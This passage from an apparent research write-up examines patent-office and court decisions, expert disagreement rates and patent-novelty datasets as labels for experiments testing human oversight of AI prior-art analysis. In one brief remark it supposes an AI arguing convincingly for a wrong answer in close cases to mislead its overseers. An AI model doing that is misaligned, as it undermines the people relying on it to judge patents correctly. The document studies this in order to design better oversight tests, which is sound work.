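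One difference between the Board and the courts is the burden of proof. At the Board, the challenger must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the claim is unpatentable. In court, the law presumes that a granted patent is valid. *Where's the Innovation* (Miller, 2013) explains that the challenger must overcome this presumption with "clear and convincing evidence". Suppose R discloses every feature of the claim, and the evidence makes it 65 per cent likely that R was public before the relevant date. The Board should cancel the claim. A court could properly uphold it, because 65 per cent is probably not clear and convincing, although judges do not put a number on that standard. A US court that upholds a patent in this way has found only that the challenger did not prove it invalid.

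Authorities also read claims by different rules. The Board used the examiners' deliberately broad reading in inter partes reviews until November 2018 and then adopted the courts' approach for new petitions. A claim that is read broadly is easier to find in the prior art, so some claims that the Board cancelled under the old rule might have survived under the new one. All the decisions in Yelderman's sample date from before the change.

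The Board also has different evidence from the examiner. In the USPTO study, challengers' searches alone could take eight to ten days, far longer than an examiner has for a whole application, and the Board's final decision came on average about twelve years after the examination. The Board also had expert testimony, which it expressly credited in half of the successful grounds that relied only on documents from the original file. In one case, the examiner rejected a claim for lack of novelty over a document but later allowed the patent. The Board found the patent obvious over the same document after an expert explained what a skilled reader would have understood from it. An overseer who sees only the claim and the document is answering the examiner's question, so scoring them against an answer that depended on the expert would be unfair.

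The authorities are not fully independent of each other either. In June 2026 the Director of the US patent office, John Squires, partly vacated a Board decision because the Board had not explained why it disagreed with a court about the same claim, according to Esfandiari (2026), in *Squires Vacates-in-Part PTAB Decision Due to Board's Failure to Address Jury Verdict*. If this encourages the Board to follow earlier verdicts, its agreement with the courts will be weaker evidence that both are right.

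### Which disputes reach a decision

Very few patents are judged a second time. Yelderman compares 1,723 petitions for review in 2017 with nearly 300,000 patents granted in 2015. The patents that are judged again are unusual. Those that lost at the Board in 2021 had 218 cited references on average, compared with 56 for all patents issued that year. Of the patents that lost, 32 per cent claimed the benefit of three or more earlier applications, compared with 6 per cent of all patents issued. Companies tend to fight over valuable patents, whose owners often file families of related applications.

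Settlement then removes many of the disputes that do begin. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, why the remaining ones are not typical. In a simple version of their model, each side estimates the probability that the challenger will win. Call the challenger's estimate *p* and the owner's estimate *q*. If the challenger wins, an amount *J* passes from the owner to the challenger, and fighting costs the two sides *C* in total. A settlement that suits both exists unless

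*p* − *q* > *C* / *J*.

Yelderman gives a median cost of about $324,000 per side for a review in disputes worth $10 million to $25 million. With $10 million at stake, *C*/*J* is 0.065, so the two sides continue only if the challenger's estimate is at least 6.5 percentage points higher than the owner's. When the evidence clearly favours one side, their estimates will be similar and they settle. Gaps this large are more common when the outcome is in doubt, so the cases that reach a decision are mostly close ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake, each should win about half of these cases, whatever proportion of all patents is invalid.

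The Board's figures are far from 50 per cent. Owners often have more at stake than challengers, because an owner who loses can no longer enforce the claim against anyone, while a challenger who loses has lost only one dispute. This should lead owners to settle the cases they expect to lose, which would lower the challengers' success rate. Screening at institution raises it by removing the weakest petitions, and challengers also choose which claims to attack. Because of these effects, nobody can infer the quality of patents in general from the 78 per cent.

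Decided disputes tend to be close cases, which both helps and hurts an oversight test. An AI could most easily argue convincingly for the wrong answer in a close case, so these disputes are a demanding test of an oversight method. But a different panel might have decided them the other way. An experimenter who uses only decided disputes will also learn little about how overseers perform on the easier claims that make up most of an examiner's work.

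### Estimates for patents nobody challenged

Researchers have tried to estimate how many unchallenged patents would fail if someone challenged them. Miller studied 980 US patents on which courts had made final decisions about novelty or obviousness, in 579 cases filed between 2000 and 2010. He used a probit model to estimate the probability that a court would find a patent invalid, based on characteristics such as its technology and type of owner. He corrected this model with a second equation that estimated which patents reach such a decision. He concluded that courts would find 28 per cent of all US patents at least partly invalid. The figure was 39 per cent for software and 56 per cent for business methods.

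Joachim Henkel and Hans Zischka's *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019) estimated how a randomly chosen patent would fare in German revocation proceedings. The abstract of an early version, in UNU-MERIT's *Why most patents are invalid*, summarises the method and result. Fewer than half of nullity suits end in a decision, and the researchers argued that the patents that reach one are more likely to be valid than the rest, presumably because owners settle when they expect to lose. Their statistical analysis of 305 decisions from 2010 to 2012 supported this, predicting that about 83 per cent of randomly drawn patents would be partly or wholly invalid, slightly more than the 79 per cent that the court invalidated.

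The patent lawyer Aloys Hüttermann drew the opposite conclusion, as *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* recounts. Only about half of the defendants in German infringement cases file a nullity suit, and he assumed that the other half accept that the patent is probably valid. Counting those patents as valid raises the share of litigated patents that stand from about 20 per cent to about 60 per cent. This looks too generous, since a defendant may not file a nullity suit because it costs too much or because its product does not infringe. But Hüttermann is right that the decision to sue is also a form of selection, which removes strong patents from the sample just as settlement removes weak ones.

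The American and German estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Miller considered only novelty and obviousness, under a standard of proof that favours the patent owner. German courts don't apply that standard and can also invalidate a patent on other grounds. Both estimates also depend on assumptions about cases that no court decided, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

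Even going by the lower figure, an experimenter who labels every unchallenged patent "valid" could be wrong about more than a quarter of them. The narrower label from the examination record, "novel over reference R", avoids most of that error.

### How policy changes the labels

The number of Board decisions depends on how many trials the office opens, which has changed sharply since 2025. The office may refuse a petition for reasons unrelated to its merits, for example because a court will soon hear the same dispute. In March 2025 it began to decide whether to refuse petitions for such reasons as a separate step, before anyone assessed the merits. In October 2025 Squires also took over decisions on the merits of petitions, which the Board's judges had made until then.

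*Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) reports that the office denied about 60 per cent of petitions on discretionary grounds in June 2025 but only 15 per cent in September 2026. From 16 November 2026, panels of judges again decide whether a petition meets the legal test, although the Director still decides first whether to refuse it on discretionary grounds. If a panel opens a trial, a new panel conducts it. This should make the final decisions slightly better labels, because the judges who write them will not already have taken a position on the petition.

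The denial rate has fallen back, but the number of petitions has not recovered. Challengers filed 1,433 petitions in fiscal year 2025 but only 395 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). The *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) from Unified Patents, which itself challenges patents, counted 98 petitions for inter partes review in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the second quarter but far fewer than a year earlier. In September the office made only 24 decisions on whether to institute a review, and it opened 17 trials.

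At the end of that month, the Board had 624 matters pending. If about a quarter of them reach a final decision and novelty succeeds as often as it did in 2021, they will produce only a few dozen successful novelty grounds. An experimenter who wants late labels from this source should expect a small sample or a long wait.

Many challengers now ask instead for ex parte reexamination, in which a special unit of examiners reconsiders a granted patent without a trial. Unified Patents found that such requests made up 72 per cent of challenges at the US office in the first nine months of 2026, up from 28 per cent in the same months of 2025. The total number of challenges still fell by 27 per cent. Reexamination also produces a different kind of label, because examiners decide and the challenger plays little part after filing the request.

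A discretionary denial contains no information about novelty, but a careless program could count it as a win for the patent. In the cases that closed in fiscal year 2025, the Board held 1,420 claims patentable in final decisions. The office refused to institute on another 3,794 claims for discretionary reasons and on 4,324 for other reasons, mainly the merits. If a dataset labelled all of these claims "valid", only 15 per cent of those labels would come from a final decision, and 40 per cent would contain no information about novelty. The published outcomes for the next six months put all refusals into one category, so an experimenter has to look up the reason in each case. This isn't always possible, because some denials are summary orders without reasons. *Bipartisan Skepticism Greets Director Squires at First House Oversight Hearing* (Crouch, 2026) describes a March 2026 hearing at which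 members of Congress questioned this practice.

Policy also affects which patents get a label. Crouch reports that since March 2026 the Director has considered whether each side's products are made in the United States, and whether the challenger is a small business that the owner has sued. The Director may therefore refuse to review a patent on an American-made cup but agree to review a similar patent on an imported one. The Federal Circuit has been reluctant to intervene. In one week of February 2026, it rejected five requests to overturn refusals to review.

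According to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*, the office has also proposed a rule that would limit inter partes review, with some exceptions, to claims that nobody has already challenged in litigation. A final version has been under White House review since July 2026, according to Unified Patents. The rule would reduce the number of claims that both the Board and a court decide, and researchers need those claims to measure how often the two disagree.

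### The sources compared

The costs below are what the parties pay. They matter to an experimenter because expensive procedures attract only valuable patents.

| Source | Usual delay | Cost to the parties | Volume | What "valid" means | What "invalid" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's appeal (US) | About nine months | Low, as the panel uses the existing file | Thousands a year | The examiner's reasons did not support the rejection | The examiner's rejection was correct on the file |
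| Inter partes review | About 18 months from petition, longer with an appeal | About $324,000 per side in 2017 | 387 final decisions in fiscal year 2025, including a few post-grant reviews | The challenger did not show that the claim was more likely than not unpatentable over the documents it cited | The claim is more likely than not old or, much more often, obvious |
| US district court | Often two years or more | $1 million to $2 million in 2017 | 4,547 new cases in 2025, but few rulings on validity | The challenger lacked clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence, sometimes of a sale or use with no document |
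| European opposition | One to two years, and several more with an appeal | Moderate | A few per cent of granted patents | The claim survived the grounds that the opponent raised | The claim failed on novelty, obviousness or a ground unrelated to prior art |
| German nullity suit | About two years, longer with an appeal | Rises with the value of the dispute | 305 decisions from 2010 to 2012 in Henkel and Zischka's analysis | The claim survived the grounds that the challenger raised | The claim as granted was too broad or otherwise defective, though a narrower version may survive |

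## Estimating how often expert decision-makers disagree

Experimenters who score overseers against official decisions need to know how often those decisions are wrong, but they have no list of correct answers to check them against. Instead, they usually find questions that two qualified people have both answered and count how often the two agree.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two examiners each decide whether the same claims are novel over the same references. Each errs at rate *e*, and an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², and when both are wrong, which has probability *e*². Adding the two gives

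agreement = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*).

If the examiners agree on 80 per cent of claims, 2*e*(1 − *e*) is 0.2 and *e* is about 11 per cent.

This is an underestimate if the examiners tend to make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. They probably do, since they learned from the same manual, and if one of them mistakes a lamp for a display, the other often will too. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, they disagree at the rate 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* at 0.5, the same 80 per cent agreement implies an error rate of about 28 per cent. An experimenter cannot work out *ρ* from the agreement figure, so the figure sets only a minimum error rate. When two people give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 20 per cent of claims means that their error rates average at least 10 per cent.

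The formula also assumes that both examiners err in the same way. If so, the disagreements should split about evenly between claims that only the first examiner calls novel and claims that only the second does. If most disagreements are of one kind, one examiner is stricter than the other, and *e* no longer measures carelessness or misreading.

### Different examiners in one office

Two examiners seldom decide the same application, so researchers compare examiners whose caseloads should be alike. For *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2002) first interviewed about twenty current and former US examiners and as many patent attorneys. One person told them that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". To test this idea, they took 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit ruled on between 1997 and 2000, and compiled the records of the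 196 people who had examined them. Those records covered 298,441 patents.

The court held just over half of the 182 patents invalid. The examiner's experience and workload made no detectable difference, but a patent was more likely to be held invalid if its examiner's other patents tended to attract many citations from later ones. The researchers suggest that generous examiners allow broad claims, which get in the way of more later inventions and are easier to invalidate. This is evidence that examiners differ, but it doesn't show how often they disagree. Each patent was examined only once, and the sample contains only patents litigated as far as an appeal.

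Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed nearly 10,000 US applications filed in January 2001. Examiners with less than two years' experience granted about 66 per cent of their applications, compared with about 77 per cent for those with eight years or more. The experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents and more often granted a patent without any rejections.

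The experienced examiners probably didn't just receive better applications. Most supervisors told the researchers they hand out cases by the last digit of the serial number, which fits the near-random assignment that Frakes and Wasserman relied on. Lemley and Sampat also compared US decisions with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. New and experienced US examiners were about equally likely to grant patents on inventions the European office had approved, but experienced examiners were more likely to grant patents on those it had rejected.

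If applications are assigned almost at random, the two grant rates limit how often new and experienced examiners would disagree if both groups decided every application. The minimum is 11 per cent, the gap between the rates. The maximum is 56 per cent, because new examiners refused about 34 per cent of applications and experienced ones about 22 per cent, and the two groups might have refused entirely different applications. The grant rates therefore show that examiners disagree, but give only a wide range for how often.

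Second reviews of the same decisions narrow the estimate of how often experts disagree. *Patent Quality in the United States* (Harutyunyan, Chervenak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US patent office's quality reviewers check a random sample of about 12,000 office actions a year, claim by claim, using a form with more than 330 questions. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the reviewers found a fault under at least one section of the statute in 7 to 8 per cent of allowances. They found one in 25 per cent of final rejections in 2021 and in about 20 per cent in each of the next two years. They found faults most often on obviousness.

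These rates are hard to convert into label noise for a novelty test. A whole action counts as faulty if the examiner handles just one dependent claim among twenty badly, so the rates overstate the error rate per claim. But the reviewers read the examiner's reasons before reaching their own view. A plausible claim chart can persuade a reviewer just as it can persuade an overseer, which would hide some errors.

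Harutyunyan and colleagues also report estimates by two of the co-authors, William Matcham and Mark Schankerman, that 7 per cent of granted claims are invalid and 18 per cent of abandoned claims are valid. Their economic model covers about 20 million independent claims in applications filed from 2011 to 2013. They assess each claim by how far its wording is from the nearest earlier patent claim, and infer the required distance from the behaviour of the most conscientious examiners. This method may work on average over millions of claims, but for a single claim it misses anything that the earlier patent discloses only in its description, where examiners find many features.

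### The same invention at several offices

Companies often apply to patent the same invention in several countries, which gives researchers two or more decisions to compare. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, the US and European offices had both decided 2,140 applications by June 2008. Both offices granted 1,143 of these and neither granted 344, so they agreed on just under 70 per cent.

Some of that agreement is luck, because both offices grant more applications than they refuse. Two offices that granted at these rates but picked applications at random would still agree on 55 per cent. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it is

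(0.695 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) ≈ 0.32.

Applying the formula for *e* to 70 per cent agreement would give an error rate of about 19 per cent for each office. But the US office granted 525 applications that the European office rejected, while the reverse happened only 128 times. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from a difference in strictness or procedure.

Pending applications can also make changes over time easy to misread. Lemley and Sampat cite an earlier study by Jensen and colleagues, which found that the European office had granted 63 per cent of the US-granted applications dating from 1995. In the 2001 sample, the share was 52 per cent, but almost a quarter of the US-granted applications in that sample were still pending in Europe. Without them, the share is 69 per cent.

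A much larger study tried to separate strictness from mistakes. De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*, collected 408,133 inventions from applications filed between 2000 and 2006, each examined by at least two of the offices of Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. They gave each invention *i* an unknown merit *c*ᵢ and each office *j* a threshold *α*ⱼ. Leaving aside adjustments for such things as local applicants and the number of claims, the probability of a grant is

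P(grant) = Φ(*c*ᵢ − *α*ⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An invention exactly at the threshold has an even chance, and one far above it is almost certain to succeed. If an office refuses an invention whose estimated merit is above its threshold, or grants one below it, the researchers count a mistake.

Of the inventions examined by exactly two offices, 27.7 per cent received one grant and one refusal. Across all the inventions, 31.3 per cent had inconsistent decisions. In the model, 20.8 percentage points of this come from different standards and 10.5 from offices departing from their own standard. Japan was the strictest office and China the most lenient. The simple formula would give an error rate of about 17 per cent for the two-office cases. The model, which accounts for differences in strictness, gives an error rate of between 3 and 9 per cent of the offices' decisions.

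Even these lower figures leave out shared errors, because the model counts every unanimous decision as correct. The offices do not always work independently. When an applicant files through the international route, all the offices can use the same search report, so every office may miss a document that the report omits. The model also treats merit as a single number that covers obviousness and every other ground for refusal, so a mistaken grant need not involve a misread document.

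Another method uses outside evidence of which decision was right. In *Misclassification between Patent Offices*, Palangkaraya, Webster and Jensen (2011) compared European and Japanese decisions using a proxy for the size of the inventive step. They estimated that an application that deserved a patent had a 6.1 per cent chance of being refused, and an undeserving one had a 9.8 per cent chance of being granted. The proxy, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, was the number of later US citations. This method can detect an error that both offices made. But later citations measure an invention's influence, and an influential patent can still contain a claim that an earlier document fully disclosed.

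### The same patent before the Board and a court

The Board and a US court can rule on the same granted claim, but they apply different burdens of proof and often consider different evidence, so a count of their conflicting verdicts would not be an error rate. An experimenter could get closer to one by keeping only the cases in which both ruled on novelty, over the same document and with the same reading of the claim. There will be few of these cases, because so few Board decisions depend on novelty.

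Disputed patents also differ from other patents in who obtained them and what technology they cover. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared patents challenged in inter partes review with all patents from applications filed from 2011 to 2013. Small companies, universities and other small applicants had obtained 27 per cent of the challenged patents but 19 per cent of all patents. Biotechnology and computer networks were overrepresented among the challenged patents, and semiconductors were underrepresented.

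Appeals give a rough idea of how often judges disagree. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cremers and others, which found that appeal courts overturned the first decision in about 30 per cent of appealed patent suits. Since the losing side chooses whether to appeal, the rate of disagreement across all decisions is probably lower.

### Four causes of a different answer

In the example of the cup with a display, two decision-makers could reach opposite results for four reasons:

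- **Different law.** The inventor described the cup on a website eight months before filing, which counts against the claim in Europe but not in the United States.
- **Different claim text.** One office judged "a display", and the other judged the amended version, "a screen that shows the temperature in degrees".
- **Different art found.** One examiner found reference R and the other did not.
- **Different reading of the same passage.** Both had the same claim and R, but only one thought that the lamp was a display.

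Only the last is disagreement about prior-art mapping, the task that an overseer would be checking. None of the comparisons so far isolates it.

| Comparison | Same law? | Same claim text? | Same prior art? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners in one office with similar caseloads | Yes | No | No |
| Quality reviewer and examiner | Yes | Yes | Not always, since the reviewer also looks for missed rejections |
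| Two offices, one invention | No | Often not, after amendments | Often not |
| Board and court, one patent | Same statute, different burden of proof | Usually | Often not |

If the experimenter supplies the claim and the reference, the first three causes of disagreement don't affect the overseer's task. A disagreement rate that includes them will therefore overstate the noise in a label of the form "novel over reference R", unless the label was based on a different claim text or different art. Shared errors make the rate understate the noise, and nobody can say in advance which bias is larger.

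### What PANORAMA's experts checked

One published agreement figure seems to fill the gap. In *PANORAMA*, Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from the records of 8,143 US applications. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the rejected claims, legal grounds, cited documents and examiner's reasons from each first rejection. Seven patent professionals then checked 100 applications containing 1,874 claims, with at least three reviewing each one. Agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.751, but the reviewers disagreed on 32.55 per cent of the claims.

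These figures measure how consistently people read office actions. The reviewers saw the examiner's document beside the extracted data and marked transcription errors. Nobody asked them whether the examiner was right or whether a cited passage disclosed a feature. A reviewer who thought the examiner had misread R should still have approved an accurate record of the mistake.

The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because with three reviewers there are more chances for someone to dissent. If three people each give one yes-or-no verdict and they are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a 32.55 per cent rate of non-unanimous verdicts would correspond to about 22 per cent of pairs disagreeing. The real task was more complicated, because reviewers had to check four fields for each claim.

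The exercise does reveal label noise that arises earlier, when claims are extracted. The experts marked 141 claims as wrongly extracted, 132 of them because of the legal basis. Lim and colleagues attribute the errors to both the language model and examiners' ambiguous wording. A test that depends on separating novelty from obviousness could therefore contain wrong labels even where the examiner judged the invention correctly.

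### How far disclosure explains the decisions

If examiners mostly apply the novelty rule, a program that checks whether earlier documents disclose each feature should help to predict what they decide. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried this as part of a wider study of how much of people's judgment written criteria can capture. For patents, they divided the examiner's work into four stages and audited each one on 56,111 claims:

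1. Split the claim into elements. The program recovered about 62 per cent of the elements for which examiners had cited art.
2. Search an index of about 20 million US patent documents. This found only about 21 per cent of the examiners' citations.
3. Find the most relevant passage in each candidate document, and have a language model judge whether it discloses the element.
4. Combine the answers for the elements into a score for the claim.

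The disclosure score was almost useless for predicting an application's final outcome. The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen granted application above a randomly chosen abandoned one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Adding the disclosure score raised AUC by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The application's text alone gave an AUC of 0.654 to 0.658. The examiner's leniency, measured as the share of their other applications that were granted, gave 0.681 without any information about the invention.

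The leniency result supports the earlier evidence that examiners differ, though part of the result reflects their subject area. The examiner's unit and the filing year alone give 0.633.

Disclosure may matter more to examiners than this result suggests, because the program missed most of the documents they relied on. Whether a patent was granted was also a poor test, because the program read the claims as published before grant, while examiners usually grant a later version. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, 82 per cent of the applications that succeeded had first received a rejection. The disclosure score is the same whether the applicant then amends the claim and gets a patent or gives up.

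Spangher and colleagues also list serious defects in their labels. They treated a claim as undisclosed if the examiner had not rejected it, although the examiner might never have reached it. Some of the rejected claims had failed for reasons unrelated to prior art. The document the examiner cited was among the eight candidates for nearly every rejected claim but for none of the others, so its presence alone was almost enough to predict the label. The researchers retracted an earlier comparison between checkable and learned signals, and they mark the patent-grant task as withdrawn in their appendix.

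One figure from the third stage comes closer to measuring disagreement about mapping. When the language model had picked out the same paragraph that the examiner cited, it still answered "not disclosed" 27.3 per cent of the time. Spangher and colleagues attribute these cases to tacit or absent disclosure rather than to a fault in their program. If they are right, many examiner citations depend on knowledge that the paragraph does not state, or do not support the rejection at all. But the model may also have misread some paragraphs, and others may have supported an obviousness rejection, for which a paragraph need not disclose the whole element. The figure covers only passages that examiners thought relevant, so it provides no information about the features they called missing.

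### The missing study

An experimenter needs a study in which several examiners map the same claims to the same references without seeing the original decision or each other's answers. No such study appears to exist. The small test by Ikoma and Mitamura, for example, compared a single reader with the examination record.

The study should give every examiner the full patent description and drawings, and collect a verdict and a passage for each feature. Each examiner should also write down how they read any doubtful term, so that researchers can tell whether two examiners disagreed about what R contains or about what "display" means. The sample should include both claims that the original examiner allowed over R and claims rejected over it, since disagreement may be more common in one group.

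Verdicts on single features matter because the same error rate per feature can produce very different error rates for whole claims. Suppose a claim has six features and an examiner misjudges each one independently 3 per cent of the time. If R discloses all six, one false "missing" is enough to make the claim look novel, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent. If R lacks one feature, the examiner will wrongly find that the claim lacks novelty only by misjudging that feature and getting the other five right, which happens less than 3 per cent of the time. A single agreement rate for whole claims would hide this roughly sixfold difference.

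An experimenter could measure disagreement on a small scale by having three patent professionals independently map each claim in the oversight test's cases to the prior art. The professionals should then discuss the cases on which they disagreed. A specialist in the technology should also check a sample of the unanimous cases, because errors that all three professionals share won't show up as disagreements.

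## Using datasets that supply the prior art and ask for a judgment

Several research groups have published datasets that pair patent claims with earlier documents and official decisions, and have tested language models on them, so an experimenter does not have to start from raw patent files. When the dataset supplies the earlier document, a failed search cannot cause a wrong answer. The score then depends on the judgment an overseer would have to check, which is whether the document discloses the claim. The oldest datasets record one verdict for a whole application, while some of the newest link each feature of a claim to a passage.

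### Two early datasets

The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, is a large collection of US patent applications used for many purposes. In the task closest to novelty, a model reads an application's abstract or claims and predicts whether the patent office accepted it. The model is given no prior art, so an overseer would have nothing to check the prediction against. The office can also refuse an application for reasons unrelated to prior art.

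PatentMatch, which Julian Risch and colleagues released in 2020, pairs a claim with a single paragraph from a document listed in its European search report. The paragraph is labeled as defeating the claim if the examiner marked the document X, and as background if the examiner marked it A. These labels have the same faults as search reports, which pool the passages for several claims and use X for some obviousness objections. A paragraph can also be labeled as defeating a claim when it discloses only some of the claim's features. In the cup's chart, the three features are disclosed in three paragraphs of R, so no single paragraph defeats the claim, but this method would label each of them as if it did.

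### A claim with the passages cited against it

Ikoma and Mitamura gave models a patent claim and all the paragraphs the examiner had cited, about 900 words on average, and asked whether the claim was novel. Their dataset has 3,975 US patents on digital data processing, from applications filed in 2014 and 2015 that had received a novelty rejection. Half of the patents are tested with the original claim, which the examiner rejected, so the correct answer is "not novel", and the other half with the amended claim, which the examiner later allowed, so the correct answer is "novel". The cited paragraphs come from the first rejection in both cases.

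Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did best with access to the passages. It was right 62.4 per cent of the time after seeing two worked examples and writing out an explanation. GPT-4o reached 58 per cent at most. In the small human test, the reader who got twelve of twenty claims right with the passages got thirteen right from the claim alone. A difference of one claim is too small to mean much by itself, but the models showed the same pattern more strongly. GPT-4o got up to 72.9 per cent right without the passages, which suggests that models can guess the label from the claim's wording.

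Llama labelled 311 of 390 claims novel, and only 58 per cent of those labels were correct. Its "not novel" labels were correct 81 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that large models detect differences between two texts more easily than they detect that different words describe the same thing. This difference in reliability matters in an oversight experiment because overseers could learn to trust every "not novel" and doubt every "novel", and so appear skilled without reading any of the passages. An experimenter can prevent this by choosing cases so that the AI is equally reliable whichever verdict it gives.

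The researchers also read twenty of the model's explanations. They found no invented content, and most explanations correctly matched the claim's elements to the text. The model judged all twelve novel claims correctly but only two of the eight that were not novel. It mostly failed when the cited text implied a feature without stating it, or when it did not take the whole passage into account.

One of the twenty verdicts was correct, but the model's reasoning was wrong. The examiner had treated the "speculative instruction prefix" in the cited text as an example of the "latent modification instruction" that the claim required, and the model missed the connection. Its verdict of "novel" still matched the label, presumably because the applicant had added some other feature. A test that scored only the verdict would penalize an overseer who noticed the mistake and rejected the analysis.

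While the researchers were designing the prompt, they also found that the models often wrote a suitable explanation and then gave the wrong answer when the two options were "Novel" and "Non-Novel". They solved this by renaming the second option "Found". Anyone who uses an AI's verdicts in an oversight test should check for such slips, because an overseer who notices the contradiction may know nothing about the invention.

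### Three steps of an examiner's work

PANORAMA covers all fields of technology and divides the examiner's work into three tasks. Lim and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 on each task.

| Task | What the model sees | Best score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the documents the examiner relied on | A claim and eight candidate documents | 77.3 | 5.6 |
| Choose the paragraph to compare with the claim | A claim and five paragraphs from one document | 63.3 | 27.1 |
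| Decide whether the claim lacks novelty, is obvious or is allowable | A claim, the cited documents' abstracts and claims, and the cited paragraphs | 45.4 | 32.3 |

The models were much better at finding the relevant text than at judging it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the best score on the third task by reasoning before it answered, and most of the other models scored below chance or only slightly above it. Several gave almost the same answer every time. GPT-4o mostly answered "obvious" when it had to answer immediately, and mostly allowed the claims when it could reason first.

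Lim and colleagues also trained three small models on examples from the dataset, which raised the models' scores on the third task to between 48 and 52. Some of that gain may come from the wording of the claims, because Knappich and colleagues later got 41 on the same task with a simple classifier that saw no prior art. Much stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so 45.4 is a poor estimate of what an AI adviser would score today.

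The third task has design problems that stronger models will not fix. Every claim has to be shown with a paragraph, so a claim that the examiner did not reject is paired with a random paragraph that the examiner cited against another claim in the same application. If the examiner rejected claim 1 of the cup patent over the paragraph about the double wall, and allowed claim 7, which adds a special hinge, the overseer might have to judge claim 7 against the paragraph about the wall, which obviously does not disclose a hinge. The overseer would be right to allow the claim, but would not have made the comparison that persuaded the examiner.

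The three possible answers also overlap, since a claim rejected only for obviousness may lack novelty too. A model that answers "lacks novelty" for such a claim gets no credit, though it may be correct.

The records behind the tasks are more useful than the tasks themselves. For each of the 8,143 applications, PANORAMA has the claims before the first rejection and before allowance, the full description, the examiner's reasons, and the full text of the cited patents. It also has the drawings for the application and the cited patents. Ikoma and Mitamura discarded the figures that examiners cited, and blamed the lack of drawings for some of their human reader's mistakes. An experimenter could use PANORAMA's records to build a test in which the overseer sees what the examiner saw, keeping only the claims rejected for lack of novelty and their amended versions.

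### Passages and verdicts for single features

FiNE-Patents, the dataset that Knappich and colleagues built from European search opinions, is the most detailed of the large datasets. It has 3,658 first claims, half of them novel. The researchers had started with about 8,800 claims, but granted claims tend to be longer than the originals, so they discarded claims until both groups had the same spread of lengths. The model receives one claim and the whole of the closest earlier document, and has three jobs:

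- find the passages that disclose each feature;
- say which features are new;
- decide whether the claim is novel.

The researchers score the passages against the examiner's citations, so they use only rejected claims for that job. They score the new features against the words the applicant added before grant, so they use only granted claims there. Every claim has a label for the final verdict.

The researchers tried two methods. In the single-step method, the model reads the claim and the document once and produces the whole analysis. In the feature-by-feature method, it splits the claim into features, checks each one against the document separately, and then decides from the passages it found and its own summaries. The second method uses more than seven times as much text per claim. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which a patent office can run on its own computers. The largest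 was Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

With the single-step method, the largest model got 69.1 per cent of the verdicts right. Running it several times and combining the answers raised this to 70.7 per cent. A small trained classifier given only the claim text did better, at 75.2 per cent, so accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence that a model has compared the documents.

Finding the examiner's passages was harder. At best, the largest model returned 39 per cent of the passages the examiner had cited for a feature, and 17 per cent of the passages it returned were among those cited. Examiners need not cite every passage that discloses a feature, so some of the model's other passages may also disclose it, and these figures may understate how good the model's charts were.

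### A better chart and a worse verdict

The comparison between the two methods is the most useful result in FiNE-Patents for research on oversight. Checking features one by one made the largest model much better at identifying what was new, but less accurate in its final verdict. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the model flags most of the new text and little else, rose from 44.7 to 59.7, while its verdict accuracy fell from 69.1 to 63.3 per cent. For a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, F1 rose from 38.6 to 53.7 and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 57.9 per cent.

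The two models erred in opposite directions. The smaller one called 88.5 per cent of all claims novel. Given its accuracy, this means it recognised nearly all the novel claims but also called about 80 per cent of the others novel. One would expect this pattern from a model that occasionally marks a single feature as missing by mistake.

The largest model called only 30.2 per cent of claims novel, so it recognised only about 43 per cent of the granted claims as novel. Yet it had flagged, on average, 82 per cent of the added text in the granted claims as new. So in more than a third of the granted claims, it must have marked some of the added text as new but still judged the whole claim not novel, which contradicts the novelty rule. The model could also rate a feature "partially disclosed", and its last step may have counted such features as disclosed.

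For the cup, this would be a chart with "no" in row (c) and "not novel" underneath. An overseer could reject it without knowing anything about cups or displays. To test oversight of prior-art mapping, an experimenter should first remove such contradictions by calculating the verdict from the rows. Otherwise, overseers may score well just by checking that the verdict follows from the rows. The experimenter should also score the rows separately from the verdict, because an AI or an overseer can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

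Knappich and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they were looking at the wrong passages. They gave the smaller model the passages the examiner had cited instead of the ones it had found. Its accuracy was 61.6 per cent, almost the same as the 61.5 per cent in its best feature-by-feature run. The difficulty seems to be deciding what a passage discloses. This agrees with PANORAMA, where models found the right paragraph more often than they made the right decision. The result also suggests that pointing people to the right paragraph may not be enough to help them much, although nobody has tested that on people with this dataset.

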